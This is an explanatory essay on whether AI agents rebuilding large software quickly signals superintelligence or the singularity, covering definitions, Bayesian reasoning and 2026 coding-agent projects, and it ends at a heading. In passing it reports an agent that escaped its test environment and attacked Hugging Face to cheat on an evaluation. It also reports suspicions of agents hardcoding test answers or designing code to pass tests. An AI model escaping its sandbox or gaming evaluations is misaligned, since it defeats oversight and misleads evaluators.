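# Whether very fast software production by AI would be a sign of superintelligence or the singularity

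## What superintelligence, singularity and takeoff mean

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The singularity is a hypothetical period when AI that improves AI drives technological change too fast for people to foresee or follow. Both ideas are decades old, but they have returned to everyday debate because AI systems now produce in days or weeks software that would take a team of programmers months or years. Some people see that speed as a sign that superintelligence or the singularity has arrived.

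Suppose an AI rebuilds in three weeks a program that people took twenty years to write. The new version opens the same files, gives the same answers and runs as fast. This would show that the AI can write a great deal of working code, and that it needed about one 350th of the calendar time. It is much less clear whether the AI could also have invented the program, run a hospital or designed a better AI than itself. People use terms like "superintelligence" so loosely that two of them can agree on every fact about the project and still disagree about whether it shows superintelligence.

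### Superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early and still influential definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Speed alone did not meet his definition, since he thought the machines of 1965 were already faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but less imaginative.

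Most writers now use the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definition of a superintelligent intellect as one whose cognitive performance is far above that of people "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required an intellect to far outclass the best human minds in nearly every field, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills", which nobody tests for in a rebuilt program.

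"Virtually all" allows for a few exceptions. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates this with a diagram of 20 domains, in which a superintelligence beats people in all but three. The paper uses the word "savant" for a system that far exceeds people in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are both savants.

Savants can be astonishingly fast learners. AlphaGo Zero, a system that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, made in days an improvement that would have taken a human a lifetime, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* Yet hardly anyone would call it superintelligent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, explicitly rule out its predecessor AlphaGo because it was superhuman in a single domain.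 By the same standard, an AI that could rebuild any program in a week and do nothing else would be a savant. (Whether "software" is really one domain is a fair question, since large programs draw on many kinds of knowledge.)

Authors also disagree about how far beyond people a superintelligence has to be. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues set a standard that is easier to compare with a software project. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner. Even ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years (a person-year is the work one person does in a year). If a steady team of 30 wrote the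 twenty-year program, it took 600 person-years, which is under one percent of the experts' work on one task. A superintelligence would have to meet this standard on virtually all tasks.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and the distinction matters for fast software work. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". His example is an emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. In a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a brain writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running a million times faster does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

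A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that it does best at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". It can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals could not do in any amount of time. The guide compares these forms of improvement to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

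A three-week rebuild looks most like the speed or collective form of superintelligence, but both forms require breadth. A speed superintelligence has to do *all* that a human intellect can do, and a collective one has to excel across very general domains. A team of agents that is superb at programming but mediocre elsewhere is therefore neither.

In 1998 Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. The later definition admits collectives, provided they far surpass any that exist now, and Genewein and colleagues allow that one superintelligence might consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel. A thousand cooperating agents could therefore count in principle, but they would have to outdo large human organisations at nearly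 everything.

### Singularity and takeoff

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" in this debate. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected technology to bring this about between 2005 and 2030 by creating entities with greater than human intelligence. The mathematician John von Neumann had already talked of an approaching singularity in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and wrote that without it people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A world where anyone can order a large program and get it within days sounds rather like that glut.

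Vinge was also wary of equating superintelligence with speed. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster. To suggest what such a mind might lack, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight.

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which Chalmers prefers, is Good's intelligence explosion. The strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

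The strict sense sounds absurd, but simple arithmetic lies behind it. Chalmers takes the example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, as the designers themselves experience time. Once AIs of human ability do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

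2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

with infinitely many doublings inside it. Physics would end the process long before that, as Chalmers points out, and Genewein and colleagues expect that in any finite system growth would bend into an S-shaped curve. What matters here is that the designers need never get any smarter. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent: an explosion in speed could happen without an explosion in intelligence, and the reverse.

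In 2026 several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun. In August Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI ("We are now, like, in the singularity") and Elon Musk, who added that AI was "already superhuman at many things". The article defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This is a much lower standard than Vinge's, which requires people to discard their models of the world, and "many things" is a lower standard than Bostrom's "virtually all domains". The article also notes that people still select the research goals and validate the results. Altman and Musk may well be right in their sense of the word without the singularity having begun in Vinge's.

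Takeoff is the transition from AI that is about as capable as people to AI that is far more capable. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, though some writers use the term only for one that lasts days, and a slow takeoff could last decades. An observer can learn little about how long the transition will take from a single impressive project, and would learn more by comparing AI's abilities at two dates during it.

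### Three claims that can come apart

There are three separate claims here: an AI is superintelligent, a singularity is under way, and takeoff will be fast. Very different futures could follow the same three-week rebuild.

If the AI producing the software improved a little every year and by 2066 outperformed the best people in nearly every field, it would be a superintelligence, but takeoff would have lasted forty years. If laboratories, factories and courts still limited how quickly inventions came into use, people could follow the changes as they happened, so there would have been no singularity.

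Companies could run a hundred million copies of an AI that never gets past the understanding of a good engineer, with the copies rewriting one another's software around the clock. Products and markets would change every month and nobody could keep track, yet the copies, even together, would still fail at plenty of work that people do well. This would be a singularity in Chalmers' loose sense, but not in Vinge's. It would involve neither superintelligence nor a takeoff, because nothing would pass far beyond human ability.

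Or perhaps little happens for thirty years, until somebody finds a new method and AI goes from human level to far beyond it in two months. Anyone who predicted in 2026 that takeoff would be fast was right, at a time when there was neither a superintelligence nor a singularity. (A completed takeoff does end in superintelligence, by definition. The claims come apart here only because one of them is a forecast.)

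If Good's argument is sound, superintelligence makes an intelligence explosion likely, and good evidence for superintelligence, the singularity or takeoff should raise confidence in the other two somewhat. But each inference from one to another needs its own supporting argument.

### How coding agents work

The systems that produce software at this speed are agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, for example to run code and read the result, until a task is done. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so on its own it could write a program but not run it. Ordinary software around the model runs the tools and the loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop connecting user, model and tools as the "core logic" of Codex, the company's coding agent.

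Suppose a user reports that a calendar program shows the wrong date on 29 February. The surrounding software sends the report to the model, along with a list of tools the model can use. The model outputs a request to search the files for the code that handles dates. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The model then outputs requests to open a file, change two lines and run the program, and the software returns the result after each step. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another tool, and the user receives that reply as the answer.

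The agent checks its work with tests, which are small programs that run part of the software on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. If the calendar still shows 1 March, the test fails, and the model receives the failure message and tries something else. The agent can repeat this hundreds of times without anyone watching. When the task is to rebuild an existing program, the agent can run the old version (the reference program) on the same input and use its output as the right answer.

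For larger projects, people run many agents on one codebase, the full set of files that make up a program. Typically each agent gets its own copy of the files and its own piece of the job, such as the file format or the printing. Version-control software records every change and merges the copies, and the tests run again on the merged result to catch pieces that work alone but fail together. Some agents may only divide up the work or review what others wrote. People usually stay involved too. *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works* (Edwards, 2026) describes tools that write code, run tests and fix bugs "with human supervision".

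As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and teams of agents take on far larger ones. Genewein and colleagues mention the translation of Bun, a 500,000-line tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Outside programming, their examples include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force.

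### How people measure the size of software

A figure like 500,000 lines is a count of lines of code, the text that programmers write and computers translate or run. The count is popular because anyone with the files can make it in seconds, but it is a poor measure of achievement. One language may need ten lines where another needs two, a careless programmer writes more lines than a careful one for the same result, and some of the best work on a mature program is deleting code. The count also includes lines that do not work.

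Person-years measure labour. Ten people who work on a program for ten years put in 100 person-years. Few projects keep good records of this, so people often estimate it from the line count, and the estimate depends heavily on how many lines they assume a programmer finishes in a year. Half a million lines represent 100 person-years at 5,000 finished lines per programmer per year, but only 20 at 25,000.

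Neither unit is the same as calendar time, and statements such as "twenty years of work in three weeks" tend to obscure the difference. A program written over twenty years could represent 40 person-years of work by two people or 4,000 by two hundred. The three weeks are also ambiguous, because the total work depends on how many agents were running. A thousand agents running for three weeks work for about 58 years in total, which is more than the 40 person-years the original took if two people wrote it.

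## The argument from decades of work done in weeks

In June 2026 the programmer Victor Taelin was trying to speed up HVM5, a program he had written for running other programs. He had left 32 AI agents working on an early version for about 20 hours each. They made it up to twice as fast but doubled the size of the file and made the code much worse. He then simplified the program and gave two newer models eight hours with it. One gained between 6 and 34 percent on most of his speed tests, and the other did better but produced a file he could not use. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Taelin reported on X that in two hours it had sped up one test by 1,770 percent, four others by more than 100 percent, and the whole set by 22 percent on average.

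Taelin suspected the model of cheating by writing the tests' expected answers into the program. When he read its explanation, he found a real optimisation that he had overlooked. Before he could check that it was correct, the model reported a bug in code he had written himself. He thought the bug was so subtle that it would have taken him hours or days to fix, if he had ever come across it. He called this "my personal singularity moment", and was more worried than happy.

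Taelin's testimony is better than most because he knew the program thoroughly and could compare the result with his own earlier attempts and those of other models. But he wrote within hours of first using the model and had not yet audited the optimisation. The word "personal" also limits his claim, since his post describes the day an AI overtook him in his own speciality. The best Go players had such a day in 2016, when AlphaGo, a savant that could only play Go, beat Lee Sedol.

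### What the company heads were talking about

The company heads who say the singularity has begun omit the qualifier "personal". In January 2026 Elon Musk said "we have entered the technological singularity". He compared it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, as LaPresse (2026) reported. A few weeks later he saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network where AI bots post to one another, according to Fortune (2026).

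In July Musk repeated the claim in reply to a post about recent AI advances. The post included a break-in by an agent running on two OpenAI models, which had escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Sam Altman made his own claim on a podcast the same month. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both statements and a reply from the analyst Brian Jackson. Jackson argued that in a real singularity, AI would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models in the break-in were trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

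Other leaders have chosen their words more carefully. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke in May of the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complains that nobody making the claim has defined the term. This is slightly unfair to Musk, who offered the event horizon as a metaphor, though the metaphor doesn't provide a way to test the claim.

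Hardly any of this rests on fast software. One possible exception is a June 2025 blog post in which Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". OpenAI had released Codex a few weeks earlier. The pseudonymous blogger prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, thinks Altman meant that coding agents had opened the way to automating AI research. On this reading, software matters as a cause of faster AI progress rather than as a sign of how intelligent AI already is. Enough copies of a mediocre programming agent could speed up research, while even a brilliant agent might not help much if researchers were mostly waiting for chips.

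The nearest thing to a published argument from speed to superintelligence is *Superintelligence is already here*, an early 2026 essay by the economics writer Noah Smith that Asia Times reprinted. Smith thinks that AI has reached roughly human ability at language, concepts and recognising patterns, and that it combines this with computers' existing ability to remember enormous amounts, work without rest and calculate very fast. An AI can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, and it can prove theorems and write code "much, much faster than any human". Smith concludes that AI is already superintelligent, although people are still better at some things. He points out that chimpanzees have better working memories than people, and nobody takes this to show that people lack intelligence.

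In Smith's account, the AI writing the code reasons about as well as a fairly smart person, and its speed and memory make it superhuman overall. He also uses a lower standard than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", and defends this by arguing that people took over the planet without being better than animals at everything. He does not think a singularity has followed. Later in 2026 he wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that superintelligence "is certainly here" and yet "the world remains much the same".

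Stefan Bauschard's more recent case for the singularity, *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026), relies on other evidence. He argues that AI now produces new knowledge, some of which helps people build better AI. His main evidence is the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He also mentions an Anthropic engineer who used Claude to adapt decades-old software to as many as 2,048 chips and factor a famous 270-digit number. Bauschard calls that "engineering muscle rather than a new mathematical attack". So even an author who believes that the singularity has begun puts little weight on fast engineering.

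### Four premises

No one seems to have set out, step by step, the inference from "AI did decades of engineering in weeks" to "AI is superintelligent". The version below, called here the compression argument, is reconstructed from what people like Smith and Taelin have written and from the premises the conclusion would need.

1. The AI's product matches what people built.
2. The labour that people spent measures the difficulty that the AI overcame.
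3. Nothing short of superhuman intelligence could overcome that difficulty so fast.
4. Ability at software stands for ability in general.

If all four are true, an AI that rebuilds a twenty-year program in three weeks is superintelligent.

Premise 1 compares two pieces of software, and it is false if the new version opens ordinary files but fails on unusual ones, lacks half the features, or is too slow or insecure to rely on. These faults are easy to miss in a demonstration. When a swarm of agents built a web browser in a week, the post announcing that it "kind of works" drew more than six million views. As Fortune (2026) remarked, a half-working browser from human engineers would not have got people talking. The premise is also false if people chose the design or stepped in whenever the agents got stuck, because then the product is only partly the AI's.

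The labour that went into making something can be a poor measure of how hard it is to reproduce. A survey crew may need years to chart an unknown coast, and a clerk can copy the finished chart in an afternoon, but the clerk has not done years of surveying. Much of the labour on an old program may likewise have gone into finding out what users wanted, or into features that the team later threw away. An AI that starts from the finished program skips that labour, and premise 2 is then false. It is also false if the AI saw the original code in training and partly remembered it. The original labour could also understate the difficulty of the AI's task, if the AI had to manage without something the original team relied on, such as asking users questions.

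Premise 3 is false if there is some other way of going just as fast. A very large number of merely competent programmers who never sleep, and who can check each change within seconds, might be enough. Smith's essay gives an example from outside software, in which GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, proposed and ran experiments that cut the cost of producing proteins by 40 percent. The system tested 6,000 combinations per round, while a human researcher might test 20 to 30 in a good month. Smith quotes an admirer who called this "roughly 150 years of traditional lab work compressed into a few weeks". The speedup is real, but a good deal of it comes from machines that can run thousands of tests at once, and a fairly ordinary scientist with the same machines would have achieved much of it too.

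Premise 3 is also true by definition if working very fast counts as a kind of superhuman intelligence, since anything that does decades of work in weeks would then have it. But a pocket calculator would have it too, and the argument would depend almost entirely on premise 4.

The argument needs premise 4 because its evidence covers only software, whereas superintelligence covers virtually all domains. One point in the premise's favour is that an AI cannot write good tax software without getting a lot of tax law right. Among people, skill at one demanding intellectual job also tends to go with skill at others, which is probably why the premise feels natural.

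It would be false if software were unusually easy for an AI to excel at, for instance because computers can check so much of the work automatically. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, deny that there is any "single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". A reader of Smith's essay made a more precise objection in the comments on Noahpinion. Computer scientists know of families of problems in which an efficient method for solving one would yield efficient methods for all the rest. The reader suspects that people who talk about superintelligence usually assume intelligence works this way, and thinks they are wrong. If the reader is right, an AI could master software and still be bad at many other things.

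The conclusion depends on all four premises being true. Someone who gives each a probability of 70 percent and considers them independent should give all four together only 24 percent, though they are probably not quite independent. On the other hand, the words "nothing short of" make premise 3 stronger than necessary. If lesser systems could do the same thing only very rarely, seeing it done would still be strong evidence of superintelligence.

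### How much a sign proves

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a sign. It is the chance of seeing the sign if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In a false alarm, the sign appears but the hypothesis is false, and in a missed case, the hypothesis is true but the sign does not appear.

Suppose there are 2,000 AI systems, of which 100, or 5 percent, are superintelligent. Suppose also that 95 of the superintelligent systems and 19 of the other 1,900, or 1 percent, can rebuild in three weeks a program that took twenty years to build. Then 114 systems can do it, and 95 of them are superintelligent. For an observer who knows only that a particular system has done it, the probability that the system is superintelligent rises from 5 percent to about 83 percent.

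Now suppose that half of the lesser systems, or 950, can do it. Then only 95 of the 1,045 successful systems are superintelligent, so the probability of superintelligence is about 9 percent. Only the lesser systems' success rate has changed, since the feat is just as impressive as before and the superintelligences are just as good at it.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

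The odds beforehand are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by a likelihood ratio of 95 (95 percent divided by 1 percent) raises them to 5 to 1, while a ratio of 1.9 (95 percent divided by 50 percent) raises them to 1 to 10. The table shows cases in between.

| Share of lesser systems that can do it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of superintelligence after the feat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 83% |
| 5% | 19 | 50% |
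| 20% | 4.75 | 20% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 9% |
| 95% | 1 | 5% |

The starting probability also matters. Someone who starts at 0.1 percent stays below 9 percent even with a likelihood ratio of 95. Someone who starts at 50 percent reaches about 66 percent with a ratio of only 1.9. Two people can therefore agree on what the AI did, and on how rarely lesser systems could do it, and still hold very different beliefs.

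In these terms, premises 1 and 2 concern whether the feat happened as described, and premises 3 and 4 amount to claiming that false alarms are very rare. Nobody has 1,900 lesser systems to count, so we have to judge the false-alarm rate. One way to inform that judgement is to look for large software feats by systems that, on other evidence, were clearly not superintelligent.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes his own trials, in which agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two very large software engineering (SWE) projects. The agents had poor judgement, chose the wrong priorities and tended to stop too early. A person who barely knew the project could often have spotted their mistakes. They still got a long way because they could recover from most mistakes by testing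 the program, seeing what was broken and trying again. The trials used models from early 2026, and later ones are better. Still, the trials show that a system with obvious weaknesses can do at least months of engineering work.

Such feats were part of the reason Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to a bit below 30 percent. In odds, that is a likelihood ratio of a little over 2 for all his new evidence, which also included models that had beaten his expectations and a large expected increase in the computing power used for training. Nearly doubling a probability is a big change for someone who works on the subject full-time, but a ratio of 2 is far below 95. The claim that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028 is also weaker than the claim that a superintelligence already exists.

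The same reasoning applies to testimony. How much weight to give a company head's claim that the singularity has begun depends on how likely he would be to say so if it had not. Musk predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, would arrive by 2025, and when it did not he moved the date to 2026, according to Electrek (2026). Altman announced the start of takeoff a year before he announced the singularity. Both men see new models before the public does, so their word should count for more than a stranger's. But both also sell AI, and they would probably have talked about a singularity even if none had begun.

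### When the sign does not appear

In the example with 1 percent false alarms, only 5 of the 1,886 systems that fail to perform the feat are superintelligent, or about 0.3 percent. A system that fails is therefore almost certainly not superintelligent, which makes failure look like excellent evidence against superintelligence.

But that result depends on a superintelligence performing the feat 95 percent of the time where the observer can see it. Its owners might keep it secret, or use it to design drugs. Perhaps nobody wants a copy of the old program. A superintelligence that expected people to restrict it might also prefer to look ordinary. Suppose that outsiders would see only 20 of the 100 superintelligences perform the feat, while the lesser systems stay as they were. Then 80 of the 1,961 systems that nobody has seen do it are superintelligent, and the probability falls only from 5 percent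 to about 4 percent. (It does have to fall a little. If seeing the feat would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower it.)

People make this mistake about companies too. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples, such as the inference that if superintelligence were near, OpenAI would not be selling advertisements or Anthropic would not have a dozen open jobs for software developers. These inferences have some force, but perhaps not much, because a company that expected superintelligence in two years would still have bills to pay and might want the developers to help it get there first.

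A singularity could be hard to notice even for people living through it. Bostrom, quoted in The Week, extends the black hole comparison by saying that someone who falls in crosses the event horizon and is cut off forever, while "everything still seems the same as before". If he is right, ordinary life continuing is weak evidence against a singularity. It would be stronger evidence against Vinge's version, in which people have to discard their models of the world, since they would presumably notice doing that.

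### Why it helps to name the sign in advance

Musk took a social network for bots as a sign of the singularity, and later a break-in at Hugging Face and a run of mathematical results. These events have little in common except that they surprised people. Signs chosen after the event are weak evidence because there are so many candidates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 feats would each make people say "singularity", and that each has a 1 percent chance of happening this year without one. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens without a singularity is 63 percent. Even if a singularity were certain to produce at least one, learning that one or more had happened would raise the probability of a singularity only from 5 percent to just under 8 percent.

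The sense of living at a turning point is also a poor guide. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth notes that from any point on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past irrelevantly flat. People would have this sense at every date, so having it now is very little evidence that the present is different.

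Sceptics can cheat too, by deciding after each feat that it never required intelligence. Smith observes that a century ago people would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence, but stopped once computers had both. He thinks this was fair because computers were very powerful but very narrow. But a sceptic who revises the standard every time can never lose the argument. A test that both sides accept beforehand prevents this, and also stops enthusiasts from citing whichever surprise comes along.

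Marcus has a test of this kind, a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks that include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. In the summer of 2026 Marcus counted no more than two as done. The count predates the big proofs of that autumn and may already be too low, but anyone can use the list to argue about it item by item.

A list of signs can be fixed in advance and still leave too much room for interpretation. In *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, the AI commentator Alan Thompson (2024) published fifty signs of superintelligence. He defines superintelligence more loosely than Bostrom does, as expert human performance in practically any field. One sign is that AI recursively optimises its own code. In November 2026 Thompson logged under this sign a prototype operating system that one engineer had built in eight days with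 more than 1,000 agents. This was strikingly fast, but an operating system is not the AI's own code, so Thompson decided that it fitted the sign only after it had been built. The same month he logged the discovery of a lost Maya site by 48 agents, then withdrew the entry because archaeologists had already mapped the site in 2025. His list also includes faster-than-light travel, which may be physically impossible, so even a superintelligence might never achieve it.

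Naming a sign in advance does not make it a good one either. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Bauschard cites, the Riemann hypothesis was for decades the problem that people most often named as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, so nobody can accuse those who now point to the proof of choosing it afterwards. But how often the sign would give a false alarm depends on whether an AI could find such a proof and still be mediocre at most other things. Someone who watched only for the signs on a list might also miss the event that set off a singularity, which Vinge expected to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

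In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote that by the end of the year he expected AI to succeed about half the time at fairly difficult software tasks that would take people years to decades, provided that the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. He also thought it more likely than not that AI research would need people until at least the end of 2028. On his view, an AI rebuilding a twenty-year program in three weeks is roughly what we should expect by December 2026 without a superintelligence, so seeing it happen would give him little reason to think that a superintelligence did it.

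## What AI agents have built in days and weeks

Greenblatt's forecast was about work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. Nearly all the large public projects of 2026 are of this kind, including a compiler, two web browsers, part of an operating system, some very large computer-checked proofs, and copies of games and office programs. To support the compression argument, a project must first satisfy premise 1, that the AI's product matches what people built. The proofs do, but most of the other projects don't, as their makers often admit.

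### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. Much of the world's basic software is written in the language C, including the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

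The compiler is 100,000 lines long. It can build a version of Linux that boots on three processor families. It can also compile several widely used databases, the video tool FFmpeg and the 1993 game Doom, and it passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

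No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by writing a small text file, and when it finished, a new session started on another task. Carlini specified some of the design in advance, but he put most of his effort into the tests. An agent will solve whatever problem the tests define, so the tests had to be nearly perfect. He kept watching for mistakes and adding tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up automatic checks to prevent this.

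Carlini intervened when the agents reached the Linux kernel. A test suite contains hundreds of separate tests, so 16 agents can each fix a different failure. But compiling the kernel is a single task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini wrote a test that used GCC, the free C compiler that people have been developing since 1987, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random. The new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then worked, the bug was not in the new compiler's share, and if it broke, the test could narrow the search. This let each agent work on a different bug, but it depended on a finished compiler and a person who saw how to use it.

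Carlini lists several faults in the compiler. With all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so his demonstration used GCC's. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it relies on GCC for that stage. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems without fully succeeding, and thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

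Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and its C compiler Clang, read the code and its history. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, calls it "a competent textbook implementation", about what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He was impressed that an AI had kept one design coherent across so many interacting parts, and considered this a milestone, but he saw nothing novel in the compiler. Several design choices seemed meant to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, so he expected it to do worse on programs outside its test suite. Its public list of bugs appeared to confirm this.

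People also disagreed about whether the compiler was original. Carlini called the project a clean-room implementation, meaning that the agents had no access to existing compilers' code, because they had no internet connection. Critics pointed out that parts of the compiler, including standard header files, strongly resemble existing code. Lattner has no doubt that the model's training data included GCC and LLVM, and thinks the model effectively translated large parts of them into Rust, the new compiler's language. He still finds it "ridiculous" to hold this against the compiler, because he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. This is a fair defence of the agents' conduct, but it doesn't support premise 2 if the AI partly remembered finished compilers.

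At 5,000 to 25,000 finished lines per programmer per year, 100,000 lines represent 4 to 20 person-years. A team of ten would need at most two years, so the compiler was remarkably cheap but did not compress decades of a team's work into two weeks. It also suggests that fast software production can be a false alarm for superintelligence, since Opus 4.6 wrote most of a working compiler in that time and few people would call it superintelligent.

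### Two browsers

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, built FastRender, the browser that "kind of works". It began in November 2025 as a side project of an engineer, Wilson Lin. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that at the peak about 2,000 agents ran at once, roughly 300 to a machine, and made thousands of changes an hour. Planning agents divided up the work and other agents carried it out. The longest run lasted about a week, and the official research project lasted about three weeks.

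People chose the goal, built the system that coordinated the agents and put copies of the official web standards in the project's files. The agents could also compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones. Once a run had started, Lin could stop it but not steer it. In this respect FastRender was more autonomous than the compiler, whose tests Carlini kept revising.

The agents wrote over a million lines of code, and Cursor put their total output across its experiments at trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Outsiders soon noticed that the project was failing its own automatic build checks and had no build instructions. Cursor added instructions within days. Willison reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he followed them and got a working browser window. Google's home page had badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them,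 but his own site looked mostly right. When Lin demonstrated the browser a few days later, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing the code for it.

Lin said he had allowed the failed builds on purpose, because requiring every change to compile perfectly would leave thousands of agents waiting for one another. He let small errors in and relied on the agents to fix them a few changes later, and he said the errors did not pile up. This seems reasonable for FastRender, which was an experiment in coordinating agents, but it would be a worrying way to build a browser that people use for banking.

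Critics also doubted that the browser was built "from scratch", because its code included Taffy, an existing page-layout library, and QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. Lin replied that the agents had picked nearly all of these components themselves, and that his instructions had never said how much of the code they should write themselves. He believed that one agent had added QuickJS as a stopgap because others were still working on the project's own engine. He was removing Taffy in a new experiment. Willison had already pointed out that a disguised copy of an existing browser engine would not have made such obvious display mistakes. The borrowed parts weaken the claim, but much of the browser seems to be the agents' own work.

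Nobody at Cursor said the browser matched Chrome. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Lin never intended it for real use and that his colleague Jonas Nelle said he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Goldman thought a human team might need months for such a project, far less than the decades of work behind the browsers people use.

Annoyed by the publicity, a programmer known as embedding-shapes built a rival browser in three days with one agent. It has 20,000 lines of code and can display ordinary web pages. It uses no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) reports trying it on his own site, where everything appeared in the right place except one picture, which was missing.

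By then FastRender had grown to about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many as the small browser. Two thousand agents running for a week would put in 14,000 agent-days, compared with three for the small browser. The comparison is a little unfair, since FastRender attempted much more of what a browser does and had nobody steering it, but it shows how badly line counts can mislead. At the same 5,000 to 25,000 lines a year, FastRender would represent 64 to 320 person-years of work and the small browser between one and four, a difference nobody would guess from seeing the two windows side by side.

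### A kernel in 38 minutes

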